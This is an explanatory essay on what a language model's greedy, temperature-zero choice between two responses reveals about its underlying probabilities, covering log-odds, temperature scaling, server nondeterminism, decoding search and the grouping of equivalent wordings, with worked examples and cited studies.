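# What a language model's greedy choice between two responses says about its beliefs and preferences

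## How does a language model choose between two responses?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on such models. To write an answer, the software uses those probabilities to pick a next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Calculating the probabilities and picking a word are separate steps, and a user normally sees only the chosen words.

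Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to one response and 0.40 to another. Software that picks at random in proportion to these probabilities will produce the first response in about 60 of 100 runs. Software that always picks the most likely response, as it effectively does at "temperature zero", will produce the first response in all 100. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, or 0.99 and 0.01. So a user who sees 100 identical answers can't tell whether the model leans strongly or weakly towards the first response, or has nothing that should be called a belief or preference here.

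Knowing the 0.60 would help, but it would not settle the matter. The number might be a degree of belief (which philosophers call a credence), the strength of a preference, or only a reflection of which phrasing is more common in the training text. Even if it is a belief, it could be badly calibrated, meaning that claims the model rates at 60 per cent are true much more or much less often than that. All of these readings depend on where the number comes from.

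### From a prompt to probabilities

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the calculation. The model condenses the whole prompt into one list of numbers, and it holds another such list, fixed since training, for each token. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (plus, in some models, a constant for the token) to get the logit. The prompt's list changes with the prompt, so a token can score high after one prompt and low after another.

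Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

$z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support system has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising $e$ to each logit gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

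Adding 10 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes logits as the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token.

Then comes the picking. Aboulalaâ's picture for sampling, the random kind, is a line of length 1 cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable. A dart lands somewhere on the line, and the token whose piece it hits is the next token. Greedy decoding throws no dart and takes the longest piece, so the support system above would look up the order every time. (Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At 1 it changes nothing, and as it approaches zero nearly all the probability gathers on the top token, hence the equation of "temperature zero" with greedy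 decoding.)

Aboulalaâ also objects to the common description of these models as predicting "the next best word", because the model outputs the whole set of probabilities, and selecting a word from it is a further decision problem with its own standard of success. If that is right, a greedy choice (sometimes called argmax or an enacted decision) results from both the model and a rule that somebody else chose.

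### From one token to a whole response

Most responses run to more than one token. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, has a probability of 0.36. Since long products soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, programmers add logarithms instead:

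$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The formula gives the sequence log-probability, which for the three tokens is −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −1.02. Raising $e$ to that power gives back 0.36.

A whole response has a tiny probability, even when every token in it is highly predictable. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 1 in 38,000. So if the two responses in the running example are full paragraphs, the model cannot give one of them a probability of 0.60. The actual probabilities might be 0.0003 and 0.0002, with the rest spread over everything else the model could have written. *Why Steering Works* (2026), which compares pairs of complete responses in this way, notes that the two probabilities typically add up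 to less than 1. The 0.60 is then the first response's share of the pair's total probability, or 0.0003 out of 0.0005.

### Log-odds

The odds between two options are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probabilities | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
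| 0.90 and 0.10 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99 | 4.6 |

The two options are equally likely when the log-odds $L$ are zero. The first is more likely when $L$ is positive and the second when $L$ is negative, and swapping the options flips the sign. Greedy decoding between two single tokens depends only on the sign of $L$. The first option's share of the two options' combined probability is $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

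The same change in probability covers more of the scale near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 0.405 units, while going from 0.90 to 0.99, a slightly smaller change, takes 2.4.

Researchers like log-odds mostly because computing them takes only a subtraction. For two single tokens, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. In the support example, this is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, which is also the logarithm of 0.637/0.202. For two whole responses, the log-odds are the difference between the sequence log-probabilities. The probability that went to other responses cancels, so 0.0003 against 0.0002 gives 0.405, the same as 0.60 against 0.40.

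Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, apply this to yes/no questions. They add up the probabilities of the accepted wordings of "yes", do the same for "no", and take the difference of the logarithms. In their main experiments, they count the model as committed to an answer only if the log-odds in its favour reach 2 (a share of about 0.88) and the other answer does not take the lead afterwards. The running example, at 0.405, would fall well short. The figure covers only a fixed set of answers in wordings they specified, and they decline to call it a semantic belief.

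### Three ways to put the choice

One way is a forced choice, in which the model must answer with one of the given labels. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a choice between two investment portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt asks for "A or B only" and ends with the words "I choose Option". The tester then runs the model once and reads the logits of the tokens A and B. The difference between them is the log-odds of the two answers.

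A model always gives some probability to tokens other than A and B. It might put 0.57 on A, 0.38 on B and 0.05 on everything else. *Chinese Decision* (2026), a family of models built for this kind of question, normalises only the logits of the valid letters, which here would give 0.60 and 0.40. This is convenient, but it would give the same result if A had 0.012 and B had 0.008, even though the model would almost certainly have said something else. Buchanan and Foster track the total probability on the permitted labels separately, which seems better.

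Alternatively, the tester can write out both responses, feed each one to the model token by token, and record the probability the model gives each token. *JET* (2026) does this over the full vocabulary, without sampling or temperature, so the score depends on the text of the answer rather than on an arbitrary letter. The result is again a log-odds, but between two exact strings. Longer strings tend to score lower, so many testers divide the score by length. Zhang and colleagues decline to, because they argue that the divided score is no longer the probability of the answer.

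Another method is to let the model answer in its own words and then have someone classify the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the model a question without options and has a second model check the reply against a reference answer. When recent models did the checking, their verdicts matched those of human graders about as well as the graders matched each other. Several of the tested models also ranked differently than they did on multiple choice.

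When the model writes freely, each run gives a category but no probability. Under greedy decoding the category should be the same each time, so a hundred runs give the tester no more information than one. Estimating the 0.60 probability requires sampling many times at temperature 1 and counting how often each category appears. The estimate is rough, since getting the first response in 60 of 100 runs is compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.50 to 0.70, and narrowing that range to 0.55 to 0.65 takes about 400 runs. However, the count includes all the different phrasings of the same answer, which scoring two fixed strings cannot do.

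The kind of model also limits how we can get a choice from it. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is a base model trained further to answer users. A base model asked to pick A or B may continue the list with an Option C. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, therefore scores supplied solutions for base models and lets instruction-trained models write their answers.

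These methods can disagree, even on the same pair of sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested seventeen chat models on 282 pairs that differ only in emphasis. For example, in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when Pasternak scored the two sentences than when the models had to name the better one. Google's larger Gemma 4 models did much better when they had to name the better sentence, and the biggest picked the right label for 91.7% or 95.3% of pairs, depending on the prompt. On some pairs, then, the log-odds must have had opposite signs under scoring and forced choice.

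Pasternak's explanation is that a model rarely writes capitals or bold type unprompted, which distorts the comparison when it has to produce the sentences but matters less when it only reads them. A follow-up with random strings of symbols as the emphasis marks supports this, since accuracy fell more with scoring than with forced choice. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes scoring, which reflects the statistics of the words, from forced choice, which reflects an explicit judgement about them. A claim that a model "gives the first response 0.60" is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure it.

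### What the tester can get at

All the methods are available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but not always for closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, ranks the options by log-probability for open-weight models but uses generated text for closed ones, whose probabilities were unavailable. Buchanan and Foster repeatedly give the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same forced choice and estimate the underlying preference from the counts, much as economists do with human subjects.

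Providers have been restricting even this access. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can reject any request that sets the temperature. It can also reject a request that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, as Pasternak did in one version of the forced choice ("My answer is"). Where these restrictions apply, a tester cannot set the temperature to zero and can only sample repeatedly at the provider's settings and count the responses. The resulting frequencies may not equal the model's probabilities at temperature 1.

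## What does setting the temperature to zero keep, and what does it discard?

Temperature divides every logit, so it also divides the difference between any two of them. If one option leads another by log-odds of $L$ at temperature 1, its lead at temperature $T$ is $L/T$. The first option's share of the pair's combined probability is then

$$p_T = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L/T}}$$

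which is the logistic function of $L/T$. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, write out the same identity for a vocabulary of two tokens at temperature 1.

Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, use an equivalent method, raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. In the running example, at a temperature of 0.5, 0.60 and 0.40 are squared to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. The table gives the first response's share for this example and for a weaker and a stronger lead.

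| Temperature | 0.51 against 0.49 | 0.60 against 0.40 | 0.99 against 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At any temperature above zero, a tester who knows the temperature and the share can in principle recover the size of the lead, $L$, by multiplying the observed log-odds by $T$. In practice this quickly gets hard as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.1, the second response in the running example appears about once in 59 runs, and there is an 18% chance that it won't appear in a hundred runs. For the 99-to-1 pair, it would appear about once in $10^{20}$ runs.

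As $T$ shrinks to zero, $L/T$ grows without bound if $L$ is positive and falls without bound if $L$ is negative. The share therefore goes to 1 or 0, which keeps the sign of $L$ but discards its size. Chang and colleagues derive greedy decoding as this limit.

With more than two options, greedy decoding also discards the order of everything below the top. Changing the temperature to any positive value preserves that order, as Fu and colleagues point out. In the customer-support example, escalating the case was about ten times as likely as denying the request, but greedy decoding never produces either. Tests that use greedy decoding miss rare behaviour for the same reason. For responses of several tokens, the software applies the temperature at each token separately, so dividing the log-odds of two whole responses by $T$ no longer gives their exact log-odds at the new temperature.

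### Exact ties

If $L$ is zero, $L/T$ is zero at every positive temperature, so the share stays at one half as $T$ approaches zero. But greedy decoding doesn't choose at random, so the software needs a rule for ties, often to take the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. A model with no lean would then give the same response in 100 runs out of 100.

Exact ties can occur in practice because computers store logits with limited precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the smallest step by which the gap between the top two logits could change in a small Qwen model. It was 0.0625 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many servers use to run models, and 0.0078 in float16, a more precise 16-bit format. A 51-to-49 split is a gap of 0.04, so at the bfloat16 step size it would become either an exact tie or a split of roughly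 51.6 to 48.4.

### Why repeating the run does not help

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the first response's lead is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, and gets that response 100 times in a row. If the runs were sampled at temperature 1, this settles the question, because the chance of that result is 37% if the lead is 99 to 1 and about 1 in $10^{29}$ if it is 51 to 49. If the runs were greedy, the chance is 100% in both cases, so the tester learns nothing about the size of the lead.

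This makes "consistency" at temperature zero a poor measure to report. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) reports perfect consistency under greedy decoding for three models, "as expected", but Grover ran each model only once in that setting, and one of the three got 5.8% of its answers right.

### Totals over many prompts

Greedy decoding distorts totals more than it distorts any single answer. Suppose that on each of 1,000 prompts, a model gives the first response a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.45. Sampling at temperature 1 would select the first response about 550 times, and rarely more than 30 above or below that. Greedy decoding would select it all 1,000 times, which greatly exaggerates how much the model favours it.

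The two totals measure different things. A greedy total counts the prompts on which the log-odds are positive, while a sampled total adds up the probabilities. They can even disagree about which response is ahead. Let the first response have a probability of 0.55 on 600 prompts and 0.05 on the other 400. The greedy total is 600 to 400 in its favour. The expected sampled total is 330 plus 20, or 350 to 650 against it. (If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the two methods agree and the choice between them hardly matters.)

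A tester who can only get greedy answers can still learn something about how strongly a model favours one response by varying the wording, because a small lead flips more easily than a large one. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) note that small changes in text or layout can flip a model's output near a decision boundary. In their tests of text labelling, choices such as prompt wording or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points, so they recommend running several prompts and several models.

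Suppose different wordings of one question give log-odds that scatter around 0.405 in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the first response wins under greedy decoding in about 79% of wordings. If it is 2, the first response wins in 58%, and if it is 0.1, in practically all of them. The average lead is the same in all three cases. The share of wordings the first response wins therefore depends on the size of its average lead relative to the spread, and a small lead that varies little with wording can give the same share as a large lead that varies a lot. Telling these cases apart requires logits or sampled answers for at least some of the wordings.

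The other way around the problem is to ask the model to write out its probabilities. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models do this for long lists of options, such as 300 US airports as travel destinations. They mostly sampled at a temperature of 0.2, then repeated all their experiments with greedy decoding and report that their findings held. This is less surprising because the magnitudes were written in the answer itself, so greedy decoding didn't discard them. The result doesn't show whether the written numbers match the probabilities behind the model's own choices.

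### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

All of this assumes that the same prompt produces the same logits each time, which is often not true on real servers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

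All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, in the sentence on where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct.

The two continuations were presumably almost tied, and the count of 992 to 8 reflects how often the server happened to do its arithmetic in a way that put "Queens" ahead. The count is not an estimate of the model's probability for "Queens". A probability of 0.992 would be a lead of 4.8 in log-odds, far more than the small numerical differences described below could overturn.

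The arithmetic varies because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The researchers attribute the changes in order to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones whose order does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. They reject the common earlier explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time.

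*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this changes a token by comparing greedy runs across batch sizes for five open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems. It counted steps only up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. The token changed at between 0.3% and 1.3% of these steps. In four of the models, the replacement was always one of the top three tokens and nearly always one of the top two. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 12% of the replacements ranked below eighth, so near-ties may not fully explain the changes in that model.

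Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty sorted the flips by the gap between the top two logits. They ran the small Qwen model in float16 over 32,640 steps, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. All 62 flips occurred at gaps below 0.05, or closer than about 51.3 to 48.7. Only 4.3% of the steps had gaps that small. A control run, again with each text alone, produced no flips.

The problem is worse in bfloat16, a coarser format. In a version of the model trained further on school mathematics, half the flips happened at gaps of 0.125 or less and 95% at 0.25 or less, but the largest gap with a flip was 0.5. The running example has a gap of 0.405, so it would nearly always give the same response. Few tokens flip, but a longer answer has more chances for a flip. This model's answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere between the two conditions.

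So repeating a greedy run on a real server has some use. If the answers differ, the lead at the first token where they differ was probably small. If they agree, the tester learns much less, because the numerical differences aren't random, and more runs won't necessarily cover all of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that changing the batch size didn't change the gaps on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens it changed more than half of them at two of the three batch sizes tested. A tester could therefore get 100 identical answers on a near-tie just because the prompts were of a length at which batch size has no effect.

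The same differences affect testers who read the probabilities directly. Fu and colleagues ran four models 50 times per setting and recorded how far each token's probability moved. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, although the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. This happens because the logistic function converts a small change in the log-odds $L$ into a change in probability about $p(1-p)$ times as large. If $L$ shifts by 0.125, a probability of 0.60 moves by about 0.03 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001. The second decimal place of the 0.60 is therefore not very reliable unless the tester has controlled the batch size.

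Greedy runs can be made repeatable, but this takes more time or computation. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs about twice the memory and computation. According to Chu and colleagues, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have begun to offer repeatable modes. These modes are good for reproducing a result, but they don't increase the chosen response's lead over the other. If anything, they remove the one hint of a near-tie that repeated greedy runs could have given, because a near-tie now comes out the same way every time.

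### Do greedy and sampled answers differ in quality?

In a small but direct comparison, Grover gave three models 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (base model) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (instruction-tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
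| Mixtral-8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

Grover concludes that instruction tuning, the training behind chat models, protects against the randomness of sampling. The evidence is thin. Grover tested only one base model, and its decline amounts to about five problems out of 240. All three models are also old and weak by 2026 standards.

Greedy decoding and sampling can be equally accurate while giving different answers. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.60 on 50 questions and 0.40 on another 50, with the remaining probability on one wrong answer. Greedy decoding gets the first 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Sampling gets about 30 of the first 50 right and about 20 of the second. Both score about 50%, but on any one question the sampled answer has a 40% chance of differing from the greedy one.

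### Which models still let users set the temperature?

Anyone running an open-weight model can choose any temperature, but the option is disappearing from the leading commercial models. Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned earlier, is one example. Another is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for which requests must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*. Any other value produces an error, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many providers.

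Users apparently cannot set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at all. LiteLLM's page on the model says that it takes no temperature while reasoning is on, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max, with no "off". Google seems to let Gemini 3 customers change the temperature. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* says Google advises them to leave it at 1.0 because lower values can trap the model's hidden reasoning in loops, though this blog post was partly written with a chatbot and is not the best authority.

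OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, says temperature is no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7 "and will be ignored". A tester who asks for temperature zero there gets sampled answers without the warning that a rejected request would give, and could easily report them as greedy.

Losing temperature zero matters little for measuring how much more likely a model is to choose one response than the other. Being held at 1.0 is arguably better for this, since some argue that 1 is the only setting that isn't arbitrary. But the frequencies need careful interpretation when a model writes hidden reasoning first, because each run may reach the final choice after different reasoning. A 60-to-40 split could mean that the two responses had probabilities of 60% and 40% after the reasoning in every run, or that the reasoning made one response nearly certain in 60% of runs and the other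 nearly certain in 40%.

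## Is the greedy response the one the model gives the higher probability?

If the response is a single token, the greedy response is the one with the higher probability. With longer responses, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable text, and neither text has to belong to the kind of response (such as a refusal in any wording) with the highest total probability. A tester who treats the greedy response as the most probable text or kind of response can get both the sign and the size of the log-odds wrong.

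### A more probable response behind a less probable first token

Suppose a model's answer is "Yes" or "No" followed by an ending, which for simplicity is also one token. "Yes" has probability 0.55 and "No" has 0.45. Three endings can follow "Yes", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two can follow "No", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| Response | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, first ending | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
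| Yes, second ending | 0.55 × 0.3 | 0.165 |
| Yes, third ending | 0.55 × 0.2 | 0.110 |
| No, first ending | 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| No, second ending | 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

Greedy decoding takes "Yes" and then the first ending, producing a response with probability 0.275. It never computes what could follow "No", so it misses the "No" response with probability 0.405. A tester who scored these two responses would find log-odds of 0.39 in favour of the "No" response, about the same as the lead in the running example, but greedy decoding would still produce the "Yes" response every time.

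Greedy decoding is well known to miss some high-probability responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, describes how choosing one token at a time can hide them. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) classes greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable text and says that other methods typically get closer. The best known of these is beam search, which extends several partial responses side by side. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, greedy decoding is still widely used, including in Google's report on its Gemini models.

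*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that it is often feasible to find the most probable text with certainty, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so a search can drop any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete response found so far. In the example, a search that has found the "Yes" response at 0.275 must still check responses that begin with "No", because that beginning has a probability of 0.45. If it had a probability of 0.25, the search could skip them.

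A greedy response with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one, since all the others together have a probability below 0.5. Short answers often reach this threshold, but long ones practically never do. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, sampled long texts from several open-weight models and recorded the probability of the most probable one. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose texts averaged about 7,500 tokens, the mean of this probability was about 6 in $10^{13}$.

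In the example, greedy decoding does choose the more probable answer, provided that each response's ending agrees with its first token. The three "Yes" responses have a combined probability of 0.55, so a yes is more probable than a no. The most probable single response is still a no, because the probability of the "No" responses is concentrated on one ending.

### Temperature can reverse the order of two responses

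Temperature can change which of two longer responses is more probable, though not which of two single tokens is. At a temperature of 0.25, the software raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales. The probability of "Yes" rises from 0.55 to 0.69. The first ending after "Yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.87, and the first ending after "No" rises from 0.9 to almost 1. The "Yes" response then has a probability of 0.60 and the "No" response 0.31, although the "No" response was more probable at temperature 1.

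The table compares this with raising the probability of each whole response to the power $1/T$ and rescaling once, over all five responses.

| Temperature | "Yes" response, token by token | "No" response, token by token | "Yes" response, as a whole | "No" response, as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.405 | 0.275 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.396 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
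| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes out the probability of a response under token-by-token temperature, which in the notation used so far is

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

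At position $t$, the software divides by $Z_t$ to make the probabilities add up to 1 again. $Z_t$ depends on the tokens already written. At a temperature of 0.25, the divisor for the second token is 0.072 after "Yes" and 0.656 after "No". Before this division, the odds favor the "No" response by 4.7 to 1. Its divisor is about nine times as large, so the division makes the "Yes" response more probable. In log-odds for "No", 0.387 divided by 0.25 is 1.55, and subtracting 2.21, the log of the ratio of the divisors, leaves −0.66.

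An ending that already has a probability of 0.9 has much less room to rise when the temperature falls than one at 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore helps a response more if its later tokens were the most likely choices but far from certain.

Liang and colleagues claim the opposite in Proposition D.1, which states that temperature never changes the order of responses by probability. They conclude that it also never moves a model's "decision boundary", the set of prompts on which the two most probable responses tie. Their proof correctly writes each token's log-probability as its logit divided by $T$, minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It then concludes that the order of responses stays the same because dividing logits by a positive number preserves their order. But once two responses differ in a token, their later tokens have different denominators, which the proof ignores.

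The example above is a counterexample, because its two leading responses tie at a temperature just under 0.5. The prompt therefore lies on the boundary at that temperature but not at 1. Temperature can't change the order of two responses that differ only in their last token, because their divisors are identical. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the experiments, because Liang and colleagues computed the gaps from the model's unscaled probabilities.

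Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling at a low temperature is not the same as sharpening whole responses, and they call the belief that it is a "common misconception". *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that, at each token, whole-response sharpening is exactly low temperature plus a correction for what tends to follow, and that the two coincide at the last token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) computes a token's correction by raising the probability of every possible continuation to the chosen power and adding up the results. For the first token of the example, the corrections are the same 0.072 and 0.656. Whole-response sharpening keeps these corrections, which token-by-token temperature divides out.

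Sharpening whole responses takes a lot of computation, because rescaling requires the total over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid computing this total. They start from one text and repeatedly rewrite it from a random position onwards. Whether they accept a rewrite depends on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, and the total cancels out of this ratio. On a set of mathematics problems, models using this method without extra training nearly matched models trained by reinforcement learning, and they sometimes beat them on other tasks. So the probability of a whole response carries useful information that greedy decoding misses, at least on problems of this type.

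### A probable kind of response with no probable wording

Suppose a model's reply to a borderline request starts with "Sure" with probability 0.40, "Sorry" with probability 0.35 or "Unfortunately" with probability 0.25. The model complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. Greedy decoding picks "Sure", so the model complies every time. At temperature 1, it refuses in 60% of runs.

In this version of the running example, the model has a probability of 0.60 of refusing and 0.40 of complying, yet greedy decoding always complies. The log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 0.13, which favours complying, while the log-odds of complying against refusing are −0.405.

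If each opening has only one continuation, the reply that starts with "Sure" is the most probable text, so an exact search would return it too. Each refusal is less probable because the probability of refusing is split between two wordings.

Temperature matters even though only one token is involved. The total probability of refusal falls from 60% at temperature 1 to 54% at 0.5 and 42% at 0.25. It drops below one half at about 0.38, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.38 makes it harder to predict whether the model will comply. A safety test at temperature 0.2 could show that this model usually complies, while users at temperature 1 would mostly see refusals.

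Real data show a faint sign of this pattern. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures from 0 to 1. The models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of cases. Larsen suggests that text sampled at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Competition between wordings of a refusal would produce the same pattern, and compliance rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

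Holtzman and colleagues named the general problem surface form competition in a 2021 paper of that title. Because the probabilities of all texts must add up to 1, different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. The paper mainly concerns multiple-choice tests that score each option by the probability of its text. On such a test, the right option can score lower than a wrong one because the model gives most of the probability to a synonym that isn't on the list.

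*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* gives an extreme example of this, using a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about seven times as probable as any one sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails, but there are about $10^{29}$ such sequences, so nobody should expect to see 100 heads.

In machine translation, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for each sentence's most probable translation and found that it was often the empty string, which benefits from being short. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that the most probable translation has so little of the total probability that it represents the model's distribution poorly, and they favoured choosing a translation by consensus among samples.

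A gap between the two most probable texts may therefore be mostly about wording. Liang and colleagues compared the top two texts in their samples by edit distance, the share of tokens one has to change to turn one text into the other. It averaged between 15% and 32%, depending on the size of the gap. So the texts are usually not exact copies, but two texts can differ in a third of their tokens and still give the same answer. They acknowledge that the top two are occasionally near-identical and discuss filtering out texts that are too similar in meaning, though they say the result is then a different quantity.

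### Adding up the wordings

In such cases we want the total probability of every text that gives the same answer. Nobody can list all those texts, so the usual approach is to sample responses and group them by answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a second language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and grouped them if they did. They then computed the entropy (a measure of how spread out probabilities are) over the groups instead of over the texts. For the three openings above, the entropy is 1.08 over the wordings and 0.67 over the two kinds, so the entropy over wordings overstates how undecided the model is about whether to refuse. Neither figure shows whether the probabilities are calibrated.

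Newer methods differ mainly in what they treat as agreement. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, describe several:

- Self-consistency groups worked solutions by their final answer and returns the answer with the most votes.
- CodeT runs sampled programs against sampled tests, so programs can agree in what they do while looking different.
- Universal Self-Consistency has a language model pick the most consistent response.
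- Latent Self-Consistency learns numerical representations of responses and uses them to find the majority.
- ModeX links complete responses by their similarity and finds the dominant one.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each sampled response by its average similarity to the other samples, without sorting them into groups, and returns the one with the highest score. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) compares this with building a new answer from pieces of several samples. Corrections to a sentence can be combined this way, but it is hard to imagine combining a refusal with a response that complies.

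All of these methods need enough samples. If the model refuses with a probability of 0.60, refusals are the majority in about 73% of sets of 9 samples, 85% of sets of 25, and 98% of sets of 101. Greedy decoding takes only one run, but in this example it always produces the less probable kind of response.

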